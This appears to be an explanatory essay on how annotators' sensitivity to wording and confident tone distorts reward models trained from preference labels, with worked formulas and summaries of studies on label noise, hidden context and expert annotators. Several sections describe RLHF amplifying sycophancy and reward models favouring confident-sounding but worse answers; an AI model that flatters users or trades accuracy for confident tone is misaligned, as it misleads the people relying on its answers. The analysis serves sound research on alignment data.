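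Experience can produce excellent intuition, as it does in master chess players and experienced nurses, two of Kahneman's examples that Kuehnhanss and colleagues mention. Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that such intuition develops only where a situation has regular patterns and people get enough practice and feedback to learn them. A chess player soon finds out that a move was bad, but a policy adviser may wait years to see the result of a reform, and even then can't be sure that the reform caused it.

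Regular feedback might reduce a framing effect by teaching people what is typical. Someone who follows basketball sees players' free-throw percentages all season and watches the shots go in or miss. Eventually a 60% shooter looks bad to them, whether the player is described as making 60% of free throws or missing 40%.

Feedback on whether wording affected a judgment is much rarer. Suppose a doctor hears that 90% of patients survive an operation, recommends it, and the patient does well. She learns something about the operation, but not whether she would have advised against it if a colleague had said that 10% die. To find out, she would have to judge the same case in both wordings without remembering her first answer, which doesn't happen in ordinary practice. Even a long career with quick feedback on outcomes may therefore leave her as susceptible to framing as when she started, except for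 operations whose survival rates she has learned.

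## What does a wording effect in the labels do to a reward model?

If annotators favour answers that sound confident, a reward model trained on their labels will learn to score those answers higher. More labels from the same people won't fix this, and the usual accuracy test won't reveal it. Some other wording effects do less damage, because they cancel out or only make the labels noisier.

### How tone gets into the score

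The effect of tone can be an extra term in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δr + bΔz)

Δr is the quality of A minus the quality of B. The feature z can be any cue in the wording, such as how confident an answer sounds, and Δz is the difference in that cue between A and B. The annotators' sensitivity to the cue is b, so b = 0 means the cue doesn't affect their choices.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores, s, until σ(s_A − s_B) is as close as possible to the proportion of annotators who choose A. The two match exactly only when:

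s_A − s_B = Δr + bΔz = (r_A + bz_A) − (r_B + bz_B)

The scores s = r + bz fit every pair, so a reward model that can detect tone and has enough data will learn r + bz instead of r.

Suppose answer A is somewhat worse than answer B (Δr = −0.5) but sounds more confident (Δz = 1). The table shows how often A would win.

| Annotators' sensitivity to tone (b) | Learned score gap, A minus B | A wins with one annotator | A wins a majority of five |
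|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 38% | 28% |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 43% | 36% |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | 57% | 64% |

With b = 0.2, annotators pick the worse answer more often than they would without the cue, but the reward model still scores the better answer higher. With b = 0.8, the reward model scores the worse answer higher.

A majority vote exaggerates whichever preference a typical annotator already has. This helps when b is 0.2 and hurts when b is 0.8, even if the five annotators judge independently, because they all tend to prefer the same answer. When b is 0.8, training on the majority labels increases the learned gap in favour of the worse answer from 0.3 to about 0.56. Training on all five votes separately would estimate the gap more precisely but leave it at 0.3 in favour of the worse answer.

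The labels also can't show whether b is a bias or a reasonable use of confidence as a sign of knowledge. The reward model would learn the same scores either way.

### Wording effects that do less harm

If a frame shifts the scores of both answers by the same amount, k, as an alarming prompt might when both answers help, k cancels in a comparison:

(r_A + k) − (r_B + k) = r_A − r_B

It doesn't cancel if annotators score the answers separately and see them under different frames.

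A preference for whichever answer appears first doesn't cancel, but it does much less harm if the developer randomises the order. Let δ be the advantage of coming first. Averaged over the two orders, the chance of choosing A is:

P = ½σ(Δr + δ) + ½σ(Δr − δ)

This is above 50% whenever A is better and below 50% whenever it is worse, however large δ is. Suppose A is better by 0.5 and δ is 0.8, as large as the tone effect that reversed the ranking above. Annotators would choose A about 61% of the time, compared with 62% if order had no effect, and the learned gap would shrink from 0.5 to about 0.43.

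The tone effect is more harmful than the position effect because changing the order of the answers doesn't remove it. Developers can show a confident answer second in half of the comparisons, but it will still sound confident.

### Training the language model can enlarge the bias

A small bias in the scores can become a large one in the language model's answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their argument starts from the standard result for RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

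new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the original model's answers, the trait is positively correlated with e^(β × score), where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. When β is small, this means that answers with the trait have a higher average score than answers without it.

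The theorem holds for any trait, including a confident tone. Suppose the original model sounds confident in half its answers, and those answers are no better or worse than the rest. After training, the share of confident answers would be e^(βb) / (1 + e^(βb)).

| | Weak push (β = 1) | Strong push (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.2 | 55% | 73% |
| b = 0.8 | 69% | 98% |

Annotators with b = 0.2 would be a real improvement, but strong optimisation would still turn their slight preference into a marked change of style. In practice, the penalty limits how far training can go, and the original model may not be so evenly divided. Shapira and colleagues show that training has little to amplify if the original model nearly always answers the same way. In their experiments, though, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they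 tried.

The problem remains even if the language model is unchanged and the reward model only chooses the best of several answers. The more answers it chooses from, the more its choice depends on whatever features are common among the very highest scorers.

### Random label errors behave differently

Besides its choice-blindness study, *Aligning to Illusions* reports an experiment on how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. The researcher trained reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. One model had 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the other had 2 billion, both small compared with commercial reward models.

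The reward margin is the average score of the preferred answers minus that of the rejected ones, measured on 8,552 test comparisons with their original labels. The margin fell by half when about 16% of the smaller model's training labels were wrong, and when about 33% of the larger model's were. Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the preferred answer scored higher, changed much less. The table gives results for the smaller model.

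| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test comparisons on which the model changed its preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The smaller margin is less alarming than it sounds. If a share q of labels is swapped at random, the chance that a label favours A becomes:

P′ = (1 − 2q)P + q

Swapping a fraction q of the labels at random moves every win probability towards 50%, but doesn't take any past it unless q exceeds one half. With 20% of labels swapped, an answer that should win 62% of the time wins 57%. The reward model's scores move closer together, but their order should stay the same if there is enough data. Halving every score gap has the same effect on the language model as halving β, so a developer could partly compensate by optimizing harder against the reward model.

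The changed preferences are more worrying because they show that the order was only partly preserved. But some of them might also appear between two models trained on clean labels from different random starting points.

To test whether this matters in use, the researcher had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing among more answers shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and it disappeared at 50%, as expected when labels carry no information. But every reward model trained on swapped labels still scored its own choices higher when it had more answers to choose from.

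Unlike random swaps, framing and tone effects push labels in a particular direction and can raise the probability of choosing the worse answer above 50%. They also affect the test labels. In the invented example with b = 0.8, a reward model that had learned only quality would prefer the better answer and agree with 43% of the labels, while one that had also learned the annotators' liking for confidence would agree with 57%. A standard accuracy test may not reveal the damage from random errors, but with a shared tone effect it will give the more biased model a higher score. The best-of-64 test has the same limitation, because its judge was trained on the original labels and any bias in them would count as quality.

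The researcher also swapped 30% of labels, chosen by how close the pairs were. Swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the clearest pairs left it largely intact. For the smaller model, 40% of preferences changed in the first case and 23% in the second. This is bad news if it holds generally, because wording is most likely to decide close calls.

It isn't obvious why swapping labels on close pairs should matter so much more than on clear ones. The paper suggests that the model learns disproportionately from close pairs. That is true when the labels are correct, because a pair the model already separates clearly needs little correction, but a wrong label on a clear pair produces an especially large correction in the wrong direction. In the Bradley–Terry penalty, swapping a label changes the pull on the score gap by the same total amount for close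 and clear pairs. The difference must therefore come from how the model generalises from one pair to another, and the result needs replicating before developers rely on it. The swaps also ignored tone, so they don't imitate a wording effect even on pairs where one is likely.

### "Best", "worst" and the question annotators answer

The random-swap experiment also gives a hint that a reward model's preferences don't come only from annotators. When half the labels were swapped, so that they carried no information about quality or style, the smaller model still tended to rank longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.39).

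Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found a pattern that they think could come from the question annotators answer. They used ten leading open reward models to score every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative each word is.

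With "best", nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply between degrees of positive feeling than of negative feeling. With "worst", the average pattern reversed, although only five of the ten showed the reversal individually. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators which answer is better, and never which is worse, may make reward models more sensitive at the positive end. If so, they would be less able to tell bad answers from terrible ones, which matters for safety.

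People sometimes weigh things differently when choosing than when rejecting. Christian and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared a holiday with striking advantages and drawbacks to a blander one. They tended to pick the striking holiday both when asked which they preferred and when asked which to cancel. If annotators behaved like that, "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?" would produce different labels, even after the answers to the second question were reversed. If annotators just named the other answer when asked which was worse, the reversed labels would match, and the choice of question would not affect the reward model.

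But the reward models' asymmetry isn't good evidence that annotators do this. Questions about the "best" and "worst" thing have different answers, so they aren't two wordings of the same question. "Love" and "hope" are equally poor answers to "What is the worst thing ever?", so there is little reason for a reward model to score them differently. A model that distinguishes finely among suitable answers and gives all unsuitable ones low scores would show the same pattern, whatever question its annotators had answered. To test whether the wording of the annotators' question causes the asymmetry, researchers would have to train one reward model on "better" labels and another on "worse" labels for the same pairs.

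It would also be hard to trace the pattern back to particular annotators. Three of the ten models came from the company Skywork. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Skywork-Reward* that the company selected its 80,000 comparisons from existing open datasets, so the labels don't come from a single annotation project with one set of instructions. Christian and colleagues say that poor documentation makes it difficult to attribute a reward model's behaviour to specific choices in its development.

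The follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for caution, because a reward model usually starts as a language model and can keep that model's biases. The researchers trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The original language models already differed in the same way.

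The difference narrowed with more data, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons. A reward model that started from a third model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. Since the labels were the same, annotators can't have caused these differences. The study didn't test whether the asymmetry between "best" and "worst" is also inherited, so its cause remains unknown.

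### Information the reward model doesn't get

A reward model can detect a confident tone, but some influences on labels are missing from its input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these influences hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They include the question an annotator answered and the annotator's identity, mood, lapses of judgment and interpretation of the instructions.

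They prove that standard training combines labels from different hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. In effect, it ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the other answers. This ignores how strongly each voter prefers one answer to another. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university applications. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave that information out, even though a few users need it badly.

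Experts can be in the same position as those few students. Suppose 10% of annotators are doctors who know that the dose in a confident answer is dangerous, and the other 90% slightly prefer that answer because it reads well. If the doctors would rate it 10 points below its rival and everyone else would rate it half a point above, the average rating favours the rival by 0.55 points. But the confident answer wins about 90% of the comparisons, because a doctor's label counts the same as anyone else's. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer would recover some of the lost information, if they use the scale in similar ways.

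Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if it adds random variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, the ranking will normally match the one based on average ratings. Ordinary lapses of attention may come close to meeting this condition, but a shared liking for confident answers doesn't, because it always favours the same kind of answer.

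They also tested what happens when annotators answer different questions. In Anthropic's dataset, annotators compared some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

| Labels used in training | Harmful reply scored above the safe one | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
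|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The question annotators answer can clearly make a large difference to a reward model. But these questions were meant to have different answers, and annotators answered them about different conversations, so the result doesn't show how much a small change in phrasing would matter.

To address this, the researchers have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the labels depend on something the model can't detect. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness labels, and 53% when it learned from both kinds of label. In another version trained on both kinds, judging answers by the low end of their range reduced the share of harmful replies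 that scored higher to 13.4%, while agreement with helpfulness labels was 66.2%.

This method could flag confident answers if annotators disagreed about them, for instance if crowd raters liked them and experts didn't. It would miss a bias that all annotators shared equally, because the labels would be consistent and the range would stay narrow.

### What expert labels can correct

Suppose crowd raters have a sensitivity to tone of 0.8 and experts 0.2, as in the first example. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a simple formula to mix labels given under normal and stressful conditions, and the same formula works for mixing crowd and expert labels:

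overall P = (1 − f) × P_crowd + f × P_expert

Crowd raters choose the worse answer 57% of the time and experts 43%. If experts supply a tenth of the labels, 56% of all labels still favor the worse answer. Experts would have to supply more than half of the labels for the majority to favor the better answer.

A developer could give expert labels more weight instead of buying more of them. With 100 expert labels and 900 from crowd raters, each expert label would need to count more than nine times as much for the experts to outweigh the crowd. That makes the result depend heavily on a few people. By the standard formula for weighted samples, 1,000 labels weighted nine to one carry about as much information as 360 weighted equally.

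Giving experts' labels extra weight reduces the tone effect only if experts are less sensitive to tone, and there is little evidence that they are. It could still improve the ranking if they are equally sensitive but notice more errors. If experts respond three times as strongly to the difference in quality, their score gap is −1.5 + 0.8 = −0.7, and they pick the worse answer only 33% of the time. This advantage is limited to questions they can check, so a developer should give them extra weight only on subjects they know.

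Another option is to give the reward model the hidden context during training, with the annotator's group and the exact question as extra inputs. The developer would then set the group to "expert" when the model scored new answers. The model could still learn from crowd labels what both groups value, without having to average their sensitivities to tone. There seems to be no published test of whether this, or weighting by expertise, makes a reward model less sensitive to wording.

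Expert datasets may also be too small to override the preferences a reward model inherits from its original language model. The practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench* gave 1,530 pairwise preferences, while Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. That difference was in preferences for certain words, and tone may be easier to change. But if the language model already favours confident prose, a few thousand labels from careful experts may not stop the reward model from favouring it too.

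## Do the findings on expert intuition carry over to reward-model training data?

The findings carry over in part. Research on philosophers, doctors and other professionals is a reasonable guide to how experts will rate the harm of requests on contested topics, where no fact settles the answer. It is a poor guide to how they will label medical or technical answers they can check, and it is little help in predicting how they will judge style.

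### The argument from analogy

Someone who doubts that hiring experts will help could argue as follows:

1. In studies of intuition and framing, wording affected experts about as much as it affected the comparison group.
2. Those comparison groups differed from the experts in the same ways that crowd raters differ from expert annotators.
3. Labelling a model's answers resembles judging the cases in those studies, at least in the ways that affect sensitivity to wording.
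4. Expert annotators' labels will therefore depend on wording about as much as crowd raters' labels do.

The claim about past results is roughly right. Philosophers, doctors and managers all showed framing effects. The clearest exception was basketball fans judging free throws, and that result depended on a fact the fans already knew. Evidence that experts catch more errors in model answers doesn't contradict this. Egler and Ross point out that a defence of experts has to show both that training makes people better at some task and that this skill protects them from the distortion in question.

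The comparison groups are a bigger weakness. The largest study of philosophers, from 2015, compared them with other academics. A developer who is thinking of replacing crowd raters with philosophers needs to know a different quantity:

S_crowd − S_philosophers = (S_crowd − S_academics) + (S_academics − S_philosophers)

S is a group's sensitivity to wording, measured as a shift in log odds. The 2015 study estimated only the difference in S between other academics and philosophers. Its odds ratios of 6.4 for other academics and 7.9 for philosophers give ln 6.4 − ln 7.9 ≈ −0.21, so the philosophers were slightly more sensitive, if anything. But if the wording would have shifted crowd raters by 1 more than the other academics, philosophers would be about 0.8 less sensitive than crowd raters, and the study's results would be the same.

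The Geneva survey of doctors and patients is closer to what a developer needs, and so is Horvath and Wiegmann's comparison of moral philosophers with lay people. Neither found a significant overall difference in framing effects, but their results don't rule out a modest advantage for experts.

### How annotation differs from judging a case

In most framing experiments, each person reads a case in one wording. An annotator usually sees two answers side by side, which can change how much a feature counts. Leong and colleagues describe joint–separate reversals, in which an option that is better on some hard-to-judge quality gets a high rating beside its rival but a low one by itself. An answer that cites four sources might look well supported until the annotator sees one that cites twelve. A rival answer could reduce framing effects by giving the annotator something other than the wording to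 compare against, but it could also make a difference in tone more obvious. Experiments with single cases can't show which effect would be larger.

The most important difference is probably that some annotators can check facts, as when a cardiologist looks up a dose, whereas a philosopher can't look up whether it is wrong to divert a runaway boxcar. Annotators may also get regular feedback, as they did in OpenAI's summarisation project, though researchers' feedback can pass on their own tastes.

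Annotators also repeat the task far more often. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), each of 73 annotators compared about 89 or 176 pairs of short programs. Someone who makes 176 comparisons will probably develop habits, such as choosing the program with more comments. A habit could make labels depend less on how the question is phrased, because the annotator has stopped thinking about the question. It could also make labels depend more on the feature the annotator habitually looks for in the answers.

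Time per judgment differs less clearly, since the academics in the 2015 study and the well-educated raters in Wu and Aji's experiment both took roughly a minute or two. Pay can differ a lot. Leong and colleagues gave the students in their first experiment course credit. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preference labels in five countries from annotators whom a labelling company paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. If the more educated annotators earned more, any comparison by education in that dataset would also be a comparison by pay.

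### The nearest direct tests

An experiment that varied both the wording of answers and the expertise of annotators would make the analogy with expert intuition unnecessary. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with preference labels.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, came fairly close. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI system that argued for a preselected ranking, and then rank them again. They kept the evidence and the recommendation the same but randomly varied whether the AI matched its manner to the participant's personality and whether it framed its arguments around the participant's circumstances and values.

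| | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched manner | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Tailored framing | 35.0% | 59.2% |

The effect of tailored framing was clear, but the effect of manner was no longer significant after correction for testing several outcomes. An exploratory analysis suggested that the AI swayed people more if they rated their own investment expertise as low. But that analysis covered the AI's advice as a whole. The study found no reliable effect of style on decisions, so it doesn't show whether expertise reduces such an effect.

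In the same experiment, tailored framing changed people's decisions but hardly affected their ratings of the AI's responses, which averaged 5.86 out of 7 with it and 5.92 without. This is a problem for the analogy because many framing experiments ask people what they would do, whereas annotators usually judge how good an answer is. A wording effect on decisions may not imply a similar effect on judgments of quality.

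In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 members of the public judged 15 chatbot replies about common health problems. The replies varied in accuracy, tone and whether they carried a disclaimer. Tone seemed to make little difference, and people who felt more confident about understanding health information trusted the replies about as much as anyone else. These results don't show whether health literacy reduces the effect of tone, which would need an interaction test. The study was also poorly suited to detecting an interaction, because 109 of the 115 people were at least somewhat confident about understanding health information, and no clinicians took part. The researchers also didn't vary tone independently of accuracy.

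Other studies either varied how answers were written or compared experts with lay people, but not both. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed the structure, jargon, length and flattery of answers and collected judgments from raters recruited through Prolific, but didn't compare their judgments with those of experts. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same answers to medical questions. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the advice. Since the two groups rated different qualities, their ratings can't show which group was more sensitive to wording.

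Until someone runs the full experiment, the analogy is most useful for making predictions. It leads to a different prediction for each of the next three tasks, which are invented.

### A medical answer with a wrong dose

Suppose annotators compare two answers about a heart drug, one of which gives a dangerous dose. Researchers write the dangerous answer in a confident version and a hedged version. Anyone who spots the error rejects that answer however it sounds. Among those who miss it, 60% choose the confident version and 40% the hedged one. If k is the share of annotators who spot the error, then:

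shift caused by tone = (1 − k) × 20 percentage points

| Invented data | Spot the error | Choose the dangerous answer if confident | Choose it if hedged | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | 10% | 54% | 36% | 18 points |
| Cardiologists | 80% | 12% | 8% | 4 points |

Annotators here can rely on knowledge instead of tone, so the cardiologists' labels should depend much less on tone, even though tone affects both groups equally when they miss the error. The gap between the groups looks smaller in log odds (0.74 and 0.45).

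Researchers should measure k directly by asking people to find errors in neutrally worded answers, because seniority may be a poor substitute. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' answers about medicines with a chatbot's. Evaluators flagged factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's 70 answers at beginner level, 33% at advanced level and 56% at expert level, and they agreed only moderately on which answers contained errors (alpha of 0.49).

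The error also has to be one that most lay people would miss. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, only 11% of people accepted the inaccurate advice about heartburn, while 36% accepted the inaccurate advice about a headache with visual disturbance. Experts could do only a little better than lay people on the heartburn advice.

The prediction would be wrong if cardiologists found far more errors in the neutral version but tone still shifted their labels by as many percentage points as it shifted the crowd's.

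### Two correct programs in different styles

If two answers are working programs that do the same thing, but one has more comments explaining the code, annotators have to judge how the programs are written, so expert knowledge can't replace style as the basis for their choice. Experienced programmers may have more reasons than crowd raters to care about style, so their choices will probably depend on it at least as much.

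Expert readers of fiction fit this pattern, and a small study of survey questions had a similar result. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), 13 experts and 238 lay participants chose between two versions of each of three survey items. For each item, most of the experts preferred the same version, while the lay participants split fairly evenly. The lay participants may not have been indifferent, though, because strong preferences in opposite directions would also produce an even split.

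Experts can also disagree about style. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), six experts assessed health counselling written by a language model. They generally agreed about whether it was correct but barely agreed about its tone (alpha of 0.15). Their criticisms included that it was condescending, too direct or unsympathetic. If programmers disagree this much about comments, their preferences could cancel out, making the average effect of style small. A fair test would therefore estimate how much style affects each person's choices over many pairs. The prediction fails if style affects the typical programmer's choices less than the typical crowd rater's.

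*Subjective Code Preferences* used pairs much like these, but it told annotators how the two programs differed. A test of this prediction should omit that explanation, because it may lead crowd raters to respond to comments they would never have noticed, which would shrink the gap between the groups.

### A harm rating on a contested topic

Finally, suppose annotators rate how harmful it would be for a chatbot to help a farmer apply for a licence to "cull" or "kill" the badgers on his land. The licence would allow the same thing whichever word is used. A lay person might infer from "cull" that the farmer has a good reason, such as disease in his cattle, whereas an ecologist already knows why farmers apply for these licences. But knowing ecology doesn't settle how much a badger's life matters compared with a cow's, so the wording might still affect that part of the ecologist's judgement.

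This task is the closest of the three to the philosophers' dilemmas. The wording should affect ecologists slightly less than crowd raters, but about as much as academics in other subjects. The prediction would be wrong if the ecologists' average rating barely moved while the other academics' moved by, say, 15 points. Comparing ecologists only with crowd raters wouldn't be enough, because general education could explain any difference between them.

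Many of these ratings may not reflect a settled preference. "Harmful" could mean harmful to the badgers, to the neighbours or to the reputation of the company that runs the chatbot, and few annotators will have thought about badger licences before. Ghafouri and colleagues note that even sophisticated people may have no stable opinion on a question that is new to them. Ecologists who have argued about culling for years may be an exception, so researchers should ask all annotators beforehand whether they have a settled view. The answers may be of limited use, though, because philosophers who reported stable opinions were not noticeably less affected by framing.

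### How much weight can the analogy bear?

The best reason to take the analogy seriously is that people bring the same reading habits to every setting. They treat tone and emphasis as signs of what a speaker knows or recommends, and they still do so after qualifying as doctors. Egler and Ross argue that biases are so common across fields that it is fair to assume that any group is susceptible unless there is evidence that it is immune.

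This supports the view that wording will affect expert annotators, but it doesn't show that the effect will be as large as it is for crowd raters. If experts were half as sensitive to wording, it would still affect their labels, but a developer might pay for the improvement.

The best reason to distrust the analogy is Egler and Ross's view that expertise protects people only against particular errors. If they are right, it is hard to learn much about pharmacists from ethicists, but the success of basketball fans can't be carried over to pharmacists either. A developer has to ask what causes a wording effect in a given task and whether the expert's knowledge removes that cause. It often will when the error is a wrong dose, but often won't for harm ratings, which matter a great deal for safety and where the philosophers' results are more relevant.

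Annotation may also prevent experts from using some of their skill. Egler and Ross point out that philosophers sometimes ask what feature of a case produced their verdict and whether they should trust it, but a preference label records only the verdict. If an ethicist suspects that the word "kill" has influenced her rating, a slider gives her no way to say so, but an option to flag the rating as doubtful would.

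### Is low sensitivity always wanted?

A developer doesn't always want annotators to ignore wording. Coyne's account of annotators' roles helps show when their reactions to wording are useful. Annotators can extend the designers' judgments, provide evidence, or have authority, meaning their decision counts because of who they are rather than because it is likely to be correct. Coyne thinks a single annotator has no such authority, but a representative group might if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

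Coyne also separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. The examples and recommended roles in the table are Coyne's, while the last column is an inference about wording.

| Question | Annotators' role | Whose reaction to an answer's wording should count |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | Nobody's, unless the wording changes the claim |
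| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about users | The developer's, perhaps informed by users' |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about community views | A representative sample's |
| Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | A representative group's |

When annotators label offensiveness, the developer wants to measure how lay people react to wording. A linguist who has studied swear words for twenty years may react less strongly to them than most people, which would make her labels worse for this purpose.

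The same reaction can be useful or mistaken depending on the task. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a lay judge reading an imitation of the novelist David Foster Wallace asked why its sentences were so unbearably long. Wallace is famous for long sentences, so their length is a poor reason to call the imitation unfaithful. But the judge's reaction would be good evidence for a developer who wanted to know what general readers enjoy.

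A representative group's decision may still depend on how the question is worded. Suppose the group wants the model to stay silent about an election when the question is "Should it remain neutral?" but to answer when the question is "Should it withhold the result?" In that case, the person who wrote the question has made the decision. Coyne suggests phrasing questions to remind annotators of their role, for example by asking them to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness as representatives of the community. This might make the task clearer, but a developer would still have to try more than one phrasing to find out whether the group's decision depended on the wording.

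Lay reactions are also a poor substitute for evidence about facts. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that participants consistently preferred explanations written by language models, even though these scored lower on several expert standards for health communication. The study suggests that clear structure and a neutral tone made the explanations seem complete and professional, even where they lacked nuance or rigour. Those preferences are good evidence of what people like to read, but not of how well it informs them.

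*Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) mostly divided the rating work sensibly. Patients rated whether answers were easy to understand and supportive in tone, and medical professionals rated their clinical accuracy. But patients also rated whether they would trust each answer in a real medical situation. A reward model trained on that rating could learn to favor answers that sound trustworthy, whether or not the advice is right. It would be safer to ask patients what they think the answer tells them to do, and have a doctor check whether that is correct.

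Even on questions where lay people's views should count, their labels can favour flattery. Shapira and colleagues describe a bias towards whichever opinion the user has expressed, which a dataset can contain even if it covers both sides of an issue equally. They expect this bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, if it arises because people like answers that agree with them. A developer could reasonably ask the prompt's writer how an answer's tone comes across, but should ask someone else whether the answer is true.
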